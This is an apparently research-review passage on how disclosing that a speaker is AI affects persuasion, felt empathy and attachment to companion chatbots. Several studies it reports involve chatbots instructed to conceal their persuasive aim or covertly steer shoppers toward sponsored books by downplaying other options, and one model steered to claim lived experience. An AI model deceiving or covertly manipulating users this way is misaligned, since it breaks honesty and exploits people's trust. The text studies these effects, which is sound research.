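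Essentialism might instead help explain why people forgive humans more easily than machines. Dietvorst and colleagues list earlier suggestions that people think humans can learn from experience and algorithms cannot. Someone who thinks a machine's nature is fixed could take a single error as proof of a permanent flaw, but see a person's error as a temporary lapse. To test this, researchers would need to measure whether people think a model can improve, then show them its errors and check whether those who think it cannot improve are the quickest to abandon it.

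## Does disclosure make a chatbot less persuasive?

Unlike a chatbot that people consult for advice, a campaign's chatbot is meant to persuade them. In most experiments, telling people that such a chatbot is AI has not reduced its influence, but telling them that it is trying to change their minds has sometimes halved that influence.

### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers ask people for their opinion of a policy, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, have them read a message or talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. The difference between the two answers reflects more than persuasion, because people recruited for their strong views tend to give a milder answer the second time whatever happens in between, and some participants want to please the researchers.

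In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the first group and 1.4 in the control group, so the arguments accounted for about 13 points of the drop.

Researchers give everyone the same persuasive chatbot and randomly decide who sees a disclosure notice. If opinions move 12 points without the notice and 9 with it, the notice reduced the shift by 3 points. Opinions may also shift for other reasons, but this affects both groups alike, so it doesn't distort the 3-point difference. If some of the 12 points came from those other reasons, the notice removed somewhat more than a quarter of the chatbot's actual persuasive effect.

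### One chatbot, three notices

For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr surveyed 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, days before the European Union began requiring chatbots to identify themselves. Each participant rated one of 60 policies. The researchers chose these from a pool of 688, favoring policies on which a chatbot had changed many minds in an earlier British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025).

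Participants then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, in what they understood to be outreach from a campaign for the policy. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and was instructed to argue with facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal.

| Notice | What participants saw | Average shift toward the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | A plain chat window | 12.6 |
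| Identity | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, stating that their partner was a chatbot and not a person, and a banner during the chat | 13.1 |
| Identity and intent | The same card, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its goal of changing their opinion and its instructions, including the one to hide that goal | 6.3 |

Participants had to keep either card open for at least ten seconds. The chatbot received no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it couldn't adjust its arguments.

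A finding of "no significant difference" often means only that the study was too small, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect big enough to matter. They set that threshold at 3.7 points in advance. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, they estimated that the identity notice changed the shift in people's opinions by 0.06 points, with a range of about two points either way. The notice also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulated they felt.

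The intent notice cut the shift by about 6.8 points compared with the identity notice, and the estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies. Only 79% of participants recalled it afterward, and the researchers estimated its effect on those who did at about 8.6 points. People who saw the intent notice openly disagreed with the chatbot in 15.5% of their chats, compared with about 7% in the other two groups. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as about five points colder, though they were not reliably angrier. They thought worse of the campaign and were more willing to see it held to account. The identity notice had no such effect on the campaign's standing.

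The card combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Learning that a chatbot was told to hide its aim may make people distrust it more than learning the aim does. Some participants may also have taken the warning as a challenge and kept their answers steady to show they weren't easily swayed. Everyone also had to stay for two rounds, whereas a voter at home could read the notice and close the window.

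### When people do not know who is speaking

The identity notice gave people little new information in that experiment, because nearly everyone recognized the chatbot as AI without it. In the group that saw no notice, 29.5% misremembered seeing an AI label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested a label on messages whose source was less obvious. In 2024 they had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Among readers who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

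The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Readers who saw an AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under two points, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. They moved 1.04 points less than readers who believed a human policy expert had written the message, a difference that could be due to chance. Older readers moved about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. The AI label credited "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", and a less flattering label might reduce persuasion more.

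In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults, recruited from a random sample of addresses, an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a version that ended with a line saying ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in learning more about the policy. The label did not significantly change their support for the policy.

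People can thus rate a message lower and still be persuaded by it, just as Abel and Johnson's readers rated an AI story lower but bid about as much to finish it. This may explain some earlier findings that people penalize messages labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human. They were rating the arguments, and their own opinions may have shifted just as much under either label.

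Experiments with live conversations have produced conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that a debunking chatbot worked about equally well whether people thought it was an AI or a human expert. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues expected the AI label to help, because people might feel less judged by a machine. Their 554 American and British participants, who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, discussed a COVID conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 7 points among those who knew their partner was AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also thought the supposed human was more neutral.

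Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on matters that affect their health, and that general wariness of chatbots has grown. Their method may also have widened the gap. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of that group, and those who remained may have been unusually trusting. In both groups, they also had the model rewrite its replies to sound human. This made the replies blunter, and people may have found bluntness odder from an AI.

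Even if the result is correct, it applies to people who believed a lie about who they were talking to. A campaign website that didn't disclose its chatbot would realistically leave out the notice, and most people who open the chat window already know they are talking to an AI. Ballot and colleagues' figures are more relevant to a machine that poses as an ordinary member of the public.

### What the speaker is and what it is for

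Some people expect a machine to be neutral and well informed, and others expect it to make things up, so the average effect of disclosure may be close to zero even if individuals react. The messages in these experiments also relied mostly on facts and evidence, which readers can weigh without caring who compiled them. Similarly, people in Kreuzbauer and colleagues' studies did not mind whether the maker of a functional object was human. An essentialist penalty should be larger for a chatbot that argues from personal experience, but none of these experiments tested that.

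Knowing a speaker's goal helps people judge how it chose its evidence. Suppose a chatbot cites four studies in which charging drivers to enter a city reduced traffic. A reader who thinks the chatbot is neutral will assume that it would have mentioned any failures, and will conclude that such charges usually work. A reader who knows that the chatbot must argue for the charge learns only that four successes exist, and can accept all four studies while discounting that conclusion.

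Marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 that people respond differently once they recognize an attempt to persuade them. The British results fit this idea. The intent notice added 0.71 points to participants' scores on a seven-point measure of awareness that the chatbot was trying to influence them, while the identity notice did not raise scores.

A notice may reduce persuasion without naming the chatbot's particular aim. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who talked with a chatbot that usually argued against their view on housing or another political question. Some first read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48%, with a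 range from 37% to 60%. Telling people which side this chatbot would take made no detectable further difference. The reduction was small, about two points on a 100-point scale, compared with nearly seven in the British experiment. There was less persuasion to reduce, since without a warning the chatbots shifted opinions by 8.4 points on average, against 12.6 in Britain.

### Steering shoppers

Orchinik and Rand's warning was about politics, where people had a position to defend, but someone choosing a novel usually has none. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 American e-book readers choose one title from a catalog of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, which most participants didn't know. Some participants used an ordinary search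 page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Results were similar across the five models.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
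| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books and hide this | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20% in the middle column. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

The warning and labels together lowered the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. The difference could be chance, or the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. Even then, about half of shoppers would still have chosen a sponsored book. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers ran the labeled version a few weeks after the unlabeled one, with newly recruited people.

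The chatbots' tactics help explain why the labels had so little effect. The models praised the sponsored books, but they also attached caveats to the other books and described them flatly, and these last two tactics best predicted whether a shopper chose a sponsored book. A "Sponsored" label beside one book doesn't show shoppers that the chatbot is underselling the rest. Some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

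Shoppers also had little reason to resist. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and shoppers lost nothing by ignoring the label. Participants could later swap their book for a dollar, and those a chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and why, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels throughout, which suggests that the labels had not made the steering clear to them.

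### Would a warning also weaken sound arguments?

An intent notice gives people a reason to resist a chatbot whether or not the chatbot's claims are true. In the British experiment, an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the notice mostly reduced the influence of true statements. That may not be harmful, because true statements can add up to a one-sided case, as with the four traffic studies. Resistance is more worrying when the chatbot is correcting a mistake.

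*Just the Facts* has the most direct evidence. Costello and colleagues told 132 conspiracy believers beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among those who weren't told. The study was too small to detect anything but a large difference, but the researchers put the chance that the conversation kept at least half its effect at 97% or more. Forbidding the chatbot to use evidence weakened the effect much more, to a drop of 3.8 points. Perhaps evidence against a conspiracy theory is more decisive than evidence for a policy, so people need to trust the speaker less. The British card also revealed that the chatbot had orders to conceal its aim, which would make people suspicious.

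Warning people that a chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive in one experiment. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds. Some participants first read that its training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. One version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, and it reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Participants who saw this version wrote longer and more argumentative replies, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Among participants who began with a firm misconception, 34.4% of those who saw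 no warning abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the version with the photograph.

Participants in that experiment had a partisan reason to reject the chatbot, which a plain statement of the chatbot's aim would not give them. A milder notice, that AI models can be biased and that developers try to correct this, reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness less than the partisan warnings did. The partisan warnings also lowered people's general trust in AI, whereas Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in trust after theirs.

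If a health agency announced that its chatbot was meant to correct vaccine myths, the chatbot would therefore probably keep most of its persuasive effect but lose some. If the British participants' reaction to the campaign is any guide, the agency's reputation would suffer too. Even honest persuaders have something to lose by disclosing their intent, so few are likely to do it voluntarily.

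## Does an AI label reduce comfort and closeness in a first conversation?

People who want company or sympathy aren't evaluating a chatbot's arguments, so they may care less about its aims than about whether anyone is there. In experiments, people feel somewhat less close to a conversation partner they believe is AI, and they find its sympathy less moving. They still grow closer to it as they talk, and after an embarrassing incident some feel calmer with a machine than with a person.

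### Fifteen minutes with a stranger

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used the Fast Friends Procedure, a set of questions psychologists developed to make strangers feel close quickly. Two people answer the same questions in turn and read each other's answers. In this study, 492 students at German universities did this by text for about 15 minutes, each with a partner of their own gender. Some answered small-talk questions, and the rest answered more personal ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship.

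The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, so no participant had a live partner. The human answers came from six of twenty students who had answered the questions in a laboratory. For the AI answers, the researchers asked PaLM 2, the model behind Google's Bard chatbot in February 2024, to invent six students aged 25 and reply as each of them. Participants typed an answer and then read the prepared one, sometimes after a few seconds' delay, as if the partner were still writing.

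For the personal questions, the researchers varied both the true source of the answers and the source participants were told, which produced four groups of about 80 people. One group read the AI's answers and believed that a human had written them, and another read the same answers and believed they came from AI. The other two groups read real students' answers under the same two labels. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost fully overlapping.

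Closeness averaged 4.17 among people who thought their partner was human and 3.72 among those who thought it was AI, a gap of about 0.25 SD with a margin of error almost as large. Closeness rose by 1.03 points during conversations labeled AI and by 1.21 points during those labeled human. More than half of the final gap must therefore have existed at the first measurement, when the partners had exchanged only their names, ages, home towns and subjects of study. The AI label seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it reduced the later increase, and the difference between the two increases could easily be chance.

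People wrote less when their partner was labelled a machine, about 182 words in total compared with 198. The share of words about themselves, their emotions or other people was nearly identical under both labels, so the shorter answers contained about 8% fewer such words and revealed slightly less overall. Kleinert and colleagues take the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation. People who wrote more also felt closer to their partner, but it is unclear whether writing more caused the closeness or resulted from it.

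When both partners were labelled as human, the AI's answers produced more closeness than the real students' answers (4.48 against 3.85). The students the AI invented had talked more about feelings and relationships. When participants thought the answers came from AI, both sets scored about 3.7 (calculated from the published averages). According to the paper's full title, AI does better "only when labelled as human", but the test of whether the AI label hurt the AI's answers more than the students' was inconclusive.

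The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money. Nearly half of the participants gave the maximum amount, so the game could not be used to distinguish between the groups. The evidence on closeness therefore comes from the circles and a similar questionnaire.

### The same kind words under two names

In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received one sympathetic reply. Either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person wrote the reply, and participants were told, truthfully or not, that it came from AI or from a human. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, partly because they concentrated on emotional support while people rushed into practical suggestions. But participants felt less heard when they believed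 a reply came from AI. According to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, the two effects were similar in size and roughly cancelled out. An honestly labeled AI reply therefore made people feel about as heard as an honestly labeled reply from an untrained stranger.

Rubin and colleagues gave everyone AI-written replies, so the writing did not differ between the human and AI labels. In their first study, people waited 60 seconds while a person or an AI supposedly wrote a response to their own experience. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a student project at Stanford, repeated this study with a newer model from Google and analyzed 272 people, compared with 725 in the original. The penalty for the AI label was about as large as before, which suggests that it did not depend on a weakness of the older model.

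The label matters much more for some kinds of sympathy than for others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which Rubin and colleagues told an AI to stress understanding, shared feeling or concern. Replies that showed understanding scored almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI, but those that expressed shared feeling or concern scored higher when labeled as human. Zhao found a similar pattern. People seem willing to believe that an AI understands their situation, but not that it feels anything about it.

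Ratings of medical advice show a similar split. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human working with an AI. Those who thought a human had written it alone found it more empathic and more reliable, but no easier to understand. Ratings did not differ between the AI label and the label for a human working with an AI.

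| Study | What people rated | Advantage of the human label (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness after an exchange of personal answers | 0.25 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | 0.34 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Shared warmth and trust | 0.43 |
| Zhao | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | 0.47 |
| Zhao | Shared warmth and trust | 0.37 |
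| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Emotional empathy of relationship advice to somebody else | 0.21 |

The gap is largest in studies where people confided something and received a reply to it, and smaller where they read advice meant for someone else or received answers that didn't depend on what they had written. Because the studies used different scales and participants, these results only weakly suggest that people care more about the source when the words are addressed to them.

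All these gaps are between an AI label and a human one. A company that says nothing gives no label, so it also matters whether people treat an unlabeled source as human. Festor and colleagues included a group with no label in their first experiment. AI-written advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for overall quality with a human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 with an AI label. The differences were not significant by the researchers' threshold, but they suggest that readers treated unlabeled advice much like human advice. However, the researchers had deliberately picked texts that earlier readers took to be human, and someone who has opened a chatbot would not assume that a human was writing.

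A label can also raise ratings of human replies while barely changing ratings of AI replies. In *Revealing the source*, Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024) asked 140 people to rate replies to personal problems from ChatGPT and from clinical psychology students. Participants believed that human counselors had written all the replies, and they rated ChatGPT's higher for authenticity, professionalism and practicality. Six months later, 111 of them rated the same replies knowing which were which. ChatGPT's ratings hardly changed, while the human ratings rose by 0.42 to 0.57 SD. The human replies now scored higher for authenticity, and the differences in professionalism and practicality were too small to distinguish from chance. No group rated the replies a second time without learning the source, so something other than the disclosure may have caused part of the change.

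### Nobody there to judge

Most of these experiments measured whether people felt understood or close to someone. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) measured whether people felt better, and an AI label helped.

A pilot study with 199 employed Americans suggests why. On a seven-point scale, they expected humans to have far more capacity for empathy than AI systems (6.41 against 2.69). They also expected humans to be more capable of judging people negatively (6.20 against 3.76).

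In the first main study, 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a bookstore and heard a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about the incident to a coworker or to an AI system, then all heard the same recorded message of support. People who thought it came from AI reported less fear of being judged (by 0.44 SD), less anxiety (by 0.57 SD) and less stress. A second study with 1,099 people added a stranger from a support hotline, in case participants had only feared facing a coworker the next day. The AI label still produced less fear and anxiety than either human label, although the difference in anxiety was smaller (0.30 SD).

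Participants in both studies reacted to an imagined incident, and the data are from 2021, before most people had used a capable chatbot. In a third study, in 2023, 448 people described a real unpleasant encounter to a human or an AI and received support in real time. Those who talked to the AI were again less afraid of being judged and felt better afterwards, though the human and AI responses were no longer worded identically. The researchers measured feelings immediately after the conversation. They limit their claims to minor slights, so the results may not apply to grief or serious illness.

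An AI label can increase comfort but reduce closeness, because people expect a machine neither to judge them nor to care about them. They find it easier to talk about a humiliating morning at work when they don't expect judgment, but the machine's sympathy means less to them if they think it doesn't care. The label might therefore appeal to someone who is ashamed but disappoint someone who is lonely.

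People do not necessarily tell a machine more, however. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. They wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, though they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. The questions covered ordinary topics such as work and social life, so participants had little reason to fear judgment. Most of them suspected that Sam was a bot too, so a human name may encourage people to talk even when they suspect they are talking to a bot. With only 22 participants, the experiment can do little more than suggest this.

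### Choosing a human and preferring the machine's reply

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided whether a person or an AI would reply, but Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht let participants choose in the four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

In the first three studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit a father who had just died. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. In the last study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. Hours later, they received replies to one or two of these from the sources they had chosen.

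| Study | Participants and situations | Choices of a human | AI replies' lead in ratings (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults, imagined misfortunes | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students, imagined misfortunes | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students, imagined good and bad events, human replies selected for quality | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 adults, their own experiences | 58.4% | 0.26 |

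The last column shows ratings of overall quality in the first study and of how heard people felt in the others. In every study, people preferred a human source but rated the AI's replies higher. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports the same pattern in the wider research.

Participants chose a human about three times in five, a modest preference. Depending on the study, 11% to 26% of participants chose AI most of the time. Some may have alternated between human and AI out of curiosity, which would pull the figures towards 50%. A person with one real problem and one choice might therefore prefer a human more strongly.

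The ratings are harder to interpret, because people rated only the replies they had chosen to read. Someone who picked AI in a given situation may have already been inclined to like its reply. The human replies also came from strangers, who were research assistants in the first two studies and online workers in the last. When Wenger and colleagues used human replies that other people had selected for quality, along with some by trained crisis responders, the AI's lead fell from more than 0.8 points to about 0.2. It is unknown whether people would still rate the AI's replies higher than a close friend's.

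People avoided AI sympathy beforehand but were pleased with it when they got it. Low expectations would explain both reactions, because someone who expects little from a machine will usually choose a human and be pleasantly surprised when they don't. In Raveendhran and Foulk's later studies, people who talked to an AI reported, more than people who talked to a human, that its empathy exceeded what they had expected.

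Disclosure affects both reactions, but it probably affects avoidance more, because people can only avoid a machine if they know it is one. Wenger and colleagues told everyone the source before they chose, so their studies did not compare disclosure with non-disclosure. A person who contacts a support line and learns that the first responder is AI can ask for a human, and on these figures more than half might do so. If the person stays, or no human is available, the remaining effect is the penalty of about 0.2 to 0.5 SD that researchers find when the words are identical.

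People who deliberately open a chatbot have already chosen to talk to an AI, so disclosure gives them little new reason to avoid it. The label may also bother them less, since USC Marshall reports that people who felt more positive about AI showed a smaller drop in feeling heard.

People judging replies to someone else may mind an AI label less than people who need comfort themselves. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 people read replies to other people's experiences. They preferred the AI's replies and rated them as more compassionate, even when they knew which ones the AI had written and even when the human replies came from crisis responders. These readers weren't seeking comfort from the writer, so it was easy for them to admire a machine's wording.

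### From one session to ordinary use

In Kleinert and colleagues' study, the partners answered set questions but could not respond to anything participants said. Real chatbots can, and in the other studies the label mattered most when people received a reply about their own experience. The penalty could therefore be larger than 0.25 SD in an ordinary chat. It could also be smaller, because participants who thought they were talking to AI read about the treasured memories and friendships of an invented 25-year-old, which they knew a machine could not have had. A chatbot that talks about itself as a chatbot would not create this conflict.

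The participants were also unlike many people who seek comfort from chatbots. Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone who had mental health difficulties or was receiving psychological treatment. Two of Wenger and colleagues' four samples were undergraduates taking part for course credit. Kleinert and colleagues' participants had not chosen to talk to a machine and were paid to finish the conversation, so a student who found it pointless had a reason to continue. In ordinary use, people who find the conversation pointless leave, and those who stay probably feel closer to the chatbot than the average participant did.

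The most important difference from ordinary chatbot use is that people in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment who were not given the AI label falsely believed their partner was human. The same was true in Ballot and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy beliefs. The gap therefore probably exaggerates the effect a notice would have in an app whose users already know they are talking to a chatbot. None of these experiments followed a relationship over weeks or years, when a user's own experience with the chatbot may matter more than any notice.

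### Does lost authenticity mean a missing essence?

Ratings of authenticity seem to support the essentialist explanation. Authenticity was the only quality on which humans clearly beat ChatGPT after Jain and colleagues revealed the sources. Rubin and colleagues also found that people rated the same message as more authentic when they thought a human had sent it. In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) attributed messages about the birth of a child or a terminal illness to a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. Ratings of authenticity and moral respect fell most sharply for ChatGPT.

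The florist is a useful comparison because a florist is human but has no personal tie to the recipient. Ratings were lower for distant sources in general, which suggests that people care about a message's history. ChatGPT was rated lowest, which suggests that people also care what kind of thing the source is. But people may also have thought it more disrespectful to use a chatbot than a florist for such an occasion, and they could object to that without holding any belief about essences.

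Low authenticity ratings may also reflect only the label, as with Abel and Johnson's story. In Jain and colleagues' study, ratings of ChatGPT's authenticity did not fall significantly when participants learned that the supposed counselor was a machine. If participants had thought a human essence was missing, those ratings should have fallen.

Effort doesn't explain the preference for humans any better. Participants in all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Perhaps they were judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the same words. In the two studies with enough data to show a difference, perceived effort was more closely linked to ratings of human replies than of AI replies, so people may treat effort as a sign of caring mainly when it comes from a person.

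The simplest account is that people doubt AI can feel. This fits the large gap in expected empathy in Raveendhran and Foulk's pilot, and it explains why the label reduces the value of concern but not of understanding. An essentialist would add that people think a machine can never feel, because of the kind of thing it is. These experiments did not test that. De Freitas and colleagues found that hearing a professor argue for robot minds made people more interested in a robot companion, so some people's doubt can change.

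The strongest hint that people value a human source for its own sake comes from a study by Rubin and colleagues, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes. People could get an AI response immediately or wait for a human. Many waited, and some did so even when the human would only read their account and not reply. Better wording cannot explain the choice to wait for someone who won't reply, but that choice need not reflect a belief in a human essence either. People may want another person to know what they are going through, whatever they believe about the inner nature of machines.

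## Does knowing that a companion is a machine prevent attachment?

People grow attached to companion chatbots even when they know the chatbots are machines. A companion chatbot is one that people build or use for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Attachment is an emotional bond that shows in closeness, a wish for contact and distress at separation. Unlike students who exchange answers with a stranger for fifteen minutes, companion users chose a machine and often named it, so studying them is a good way to test whether knowing it is a machine prevents attachment.

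### Attached and aware

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 users of Replika, an app that sells AI friends and partners, and 101 users of ChatGPT. All of them had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers also interviewed fifteen people from each group. One Replika user, a 52-year-old man, described himself as "married" to his chatbot and was expecting a virtual child with it. Yet he called this world "make-believe" and said he was "not ready" to believe his partner had thoughts and emotions. A 23-year-old doubted that ChatGPT was alive but thought deleting the app would feel like "killing it".

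Manoli and colleagues call this combination "bounded personhood", meaning that users feel deep affection for a chatbot but refuse to attribute "real" human qualities to it. However, about half of the Replika interviewees thought their chatbot's humanlike qualities were genuine. In the survey, 27.7% of Replika users believed that AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. These Replika users know they are talking to an AI but believe that an AI can have such qualities, so a notice that reads "this is an AI" would not contradict their view.

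Reddit posts give a similar impression on a larger scale. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) sorted 22,374 discussions from the forum for Character.AI, a service on which people chat with characters that other users have created. About a fifth concerned emotional attachment, a category that includes both gratitude and complaints of addiction. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. They conclude that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. Neither study can show how common attachment is, because people who chat casually have little reason to post, and Namvarpour and colleagues searched specifically for posts about attachment and overuse.

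Private conversations are better evidence of what people do. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding transcripts that were only storytelling. It looked for signs of emotional overreliance, such as compulsive use, dependence on the AI alone for comfort, or letting it make important decisions. These appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, or about twelve. The donors came from a survey of 303 companion users, of whom 167 agreed to share their chats, and people with the most sensitive chats may have declined.

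### A listener that cannot judge

Raveendhran and Foulk found that people feared judgment less when they thought support after an embarrassing incident came from AI. Companion users give the same reason for confiding in a machine over months or years. A 40-year-old woman whose disability limits her ability to leave home told Manoli and colleagues that Replika is "probably not going to reject me". A divorced man valued having "no social masks, no expectations", and a manager asked ChatGPT about things he was too embarrassed to admit he did not know. On the Character.AI forum, a user who was exploring a male identity was happy to express emotion "to something that will never tell anyone else". (Ma and colleagues paraphrased all their quotations to protect the writers.)

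These users are attracted partly because the companion is a machine, so an identity disclosure would reassure them. The chatbot will not repeat what they say to people they know, but their confidence may still be partly misplaced because companion services can keep intimate disclosures, as Namvarpour and colleagues point out. Users also still fear the judgment of other people who might find out. One Replika user kept the relationship from family and friends because "they would think I am crazy".

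Knowing that a companion is a machine makes other users sad. One person on the Character.AI forum found a bot's declarations of love "upsetting because I know it's not real". The man who is married to his Replika takes it to the park on his phone, but he told the interviewers this is not the same as holding hands with a human. Another Character.AI user built a bot of a late girlfriend, knew it was not real, and felt both numb and comforted. Someone else on the forum warned a bereaved user that a bot's slightly different personality could displace the memory of the real woman, and that the user could "lose her twice".

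This sadness is a sign of attachment, since people who felt nothing for the bot would not mind that it was unreal. A notice that the companion is AI may remind these users of something painful, which is one reason people disagree about mandatory reminders. Ma and colleagues include this disappointment under emotional attachment and do not count it separately, so their study does not show how common it is.

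### A month with warmer and colder machines

People who seek out a companion may be unusually ready to bond with one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by recruiting 2,028 British adults who matched the population in age, gender and race. For four weeks, participants talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about their own lives or about British politics.

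To vary how much the AI behaved like a friend, the researchers trained a steering vector for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activity. Adding this one made the model warmer, with more humor, more simulated emotion and even claims of lived experience, while subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. By adding or subtracting different amounts, they produced five versions, from very cold to very warm. In tests, simulated users could not undo the effect by asking for a different style, but they could when the researchers had only instructed a model to be friendly.

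Participants knew that they were talking to AI. Every Friday they rated statements from 0 to 100. The statement that measured separation distress was "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Distress was about six points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It also rose over the month in every group, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

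People's enjoyment moved the other way. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They also felt less understood by the AI over the weeks. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. By their main classification, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, although this counts any rise or fall, however small.

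At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Participants received a fixed wage, so saying goodbye took extra time without extra pay, and 44% chose to do it. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who did not. Some may only have been polite, as people often are to machines, but politeness alone should produce as many goodbyes after one conversation as after a month, and the odds were about twice as high after a month. These results come from two separate studies, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. On average, the warm versions did not produce more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

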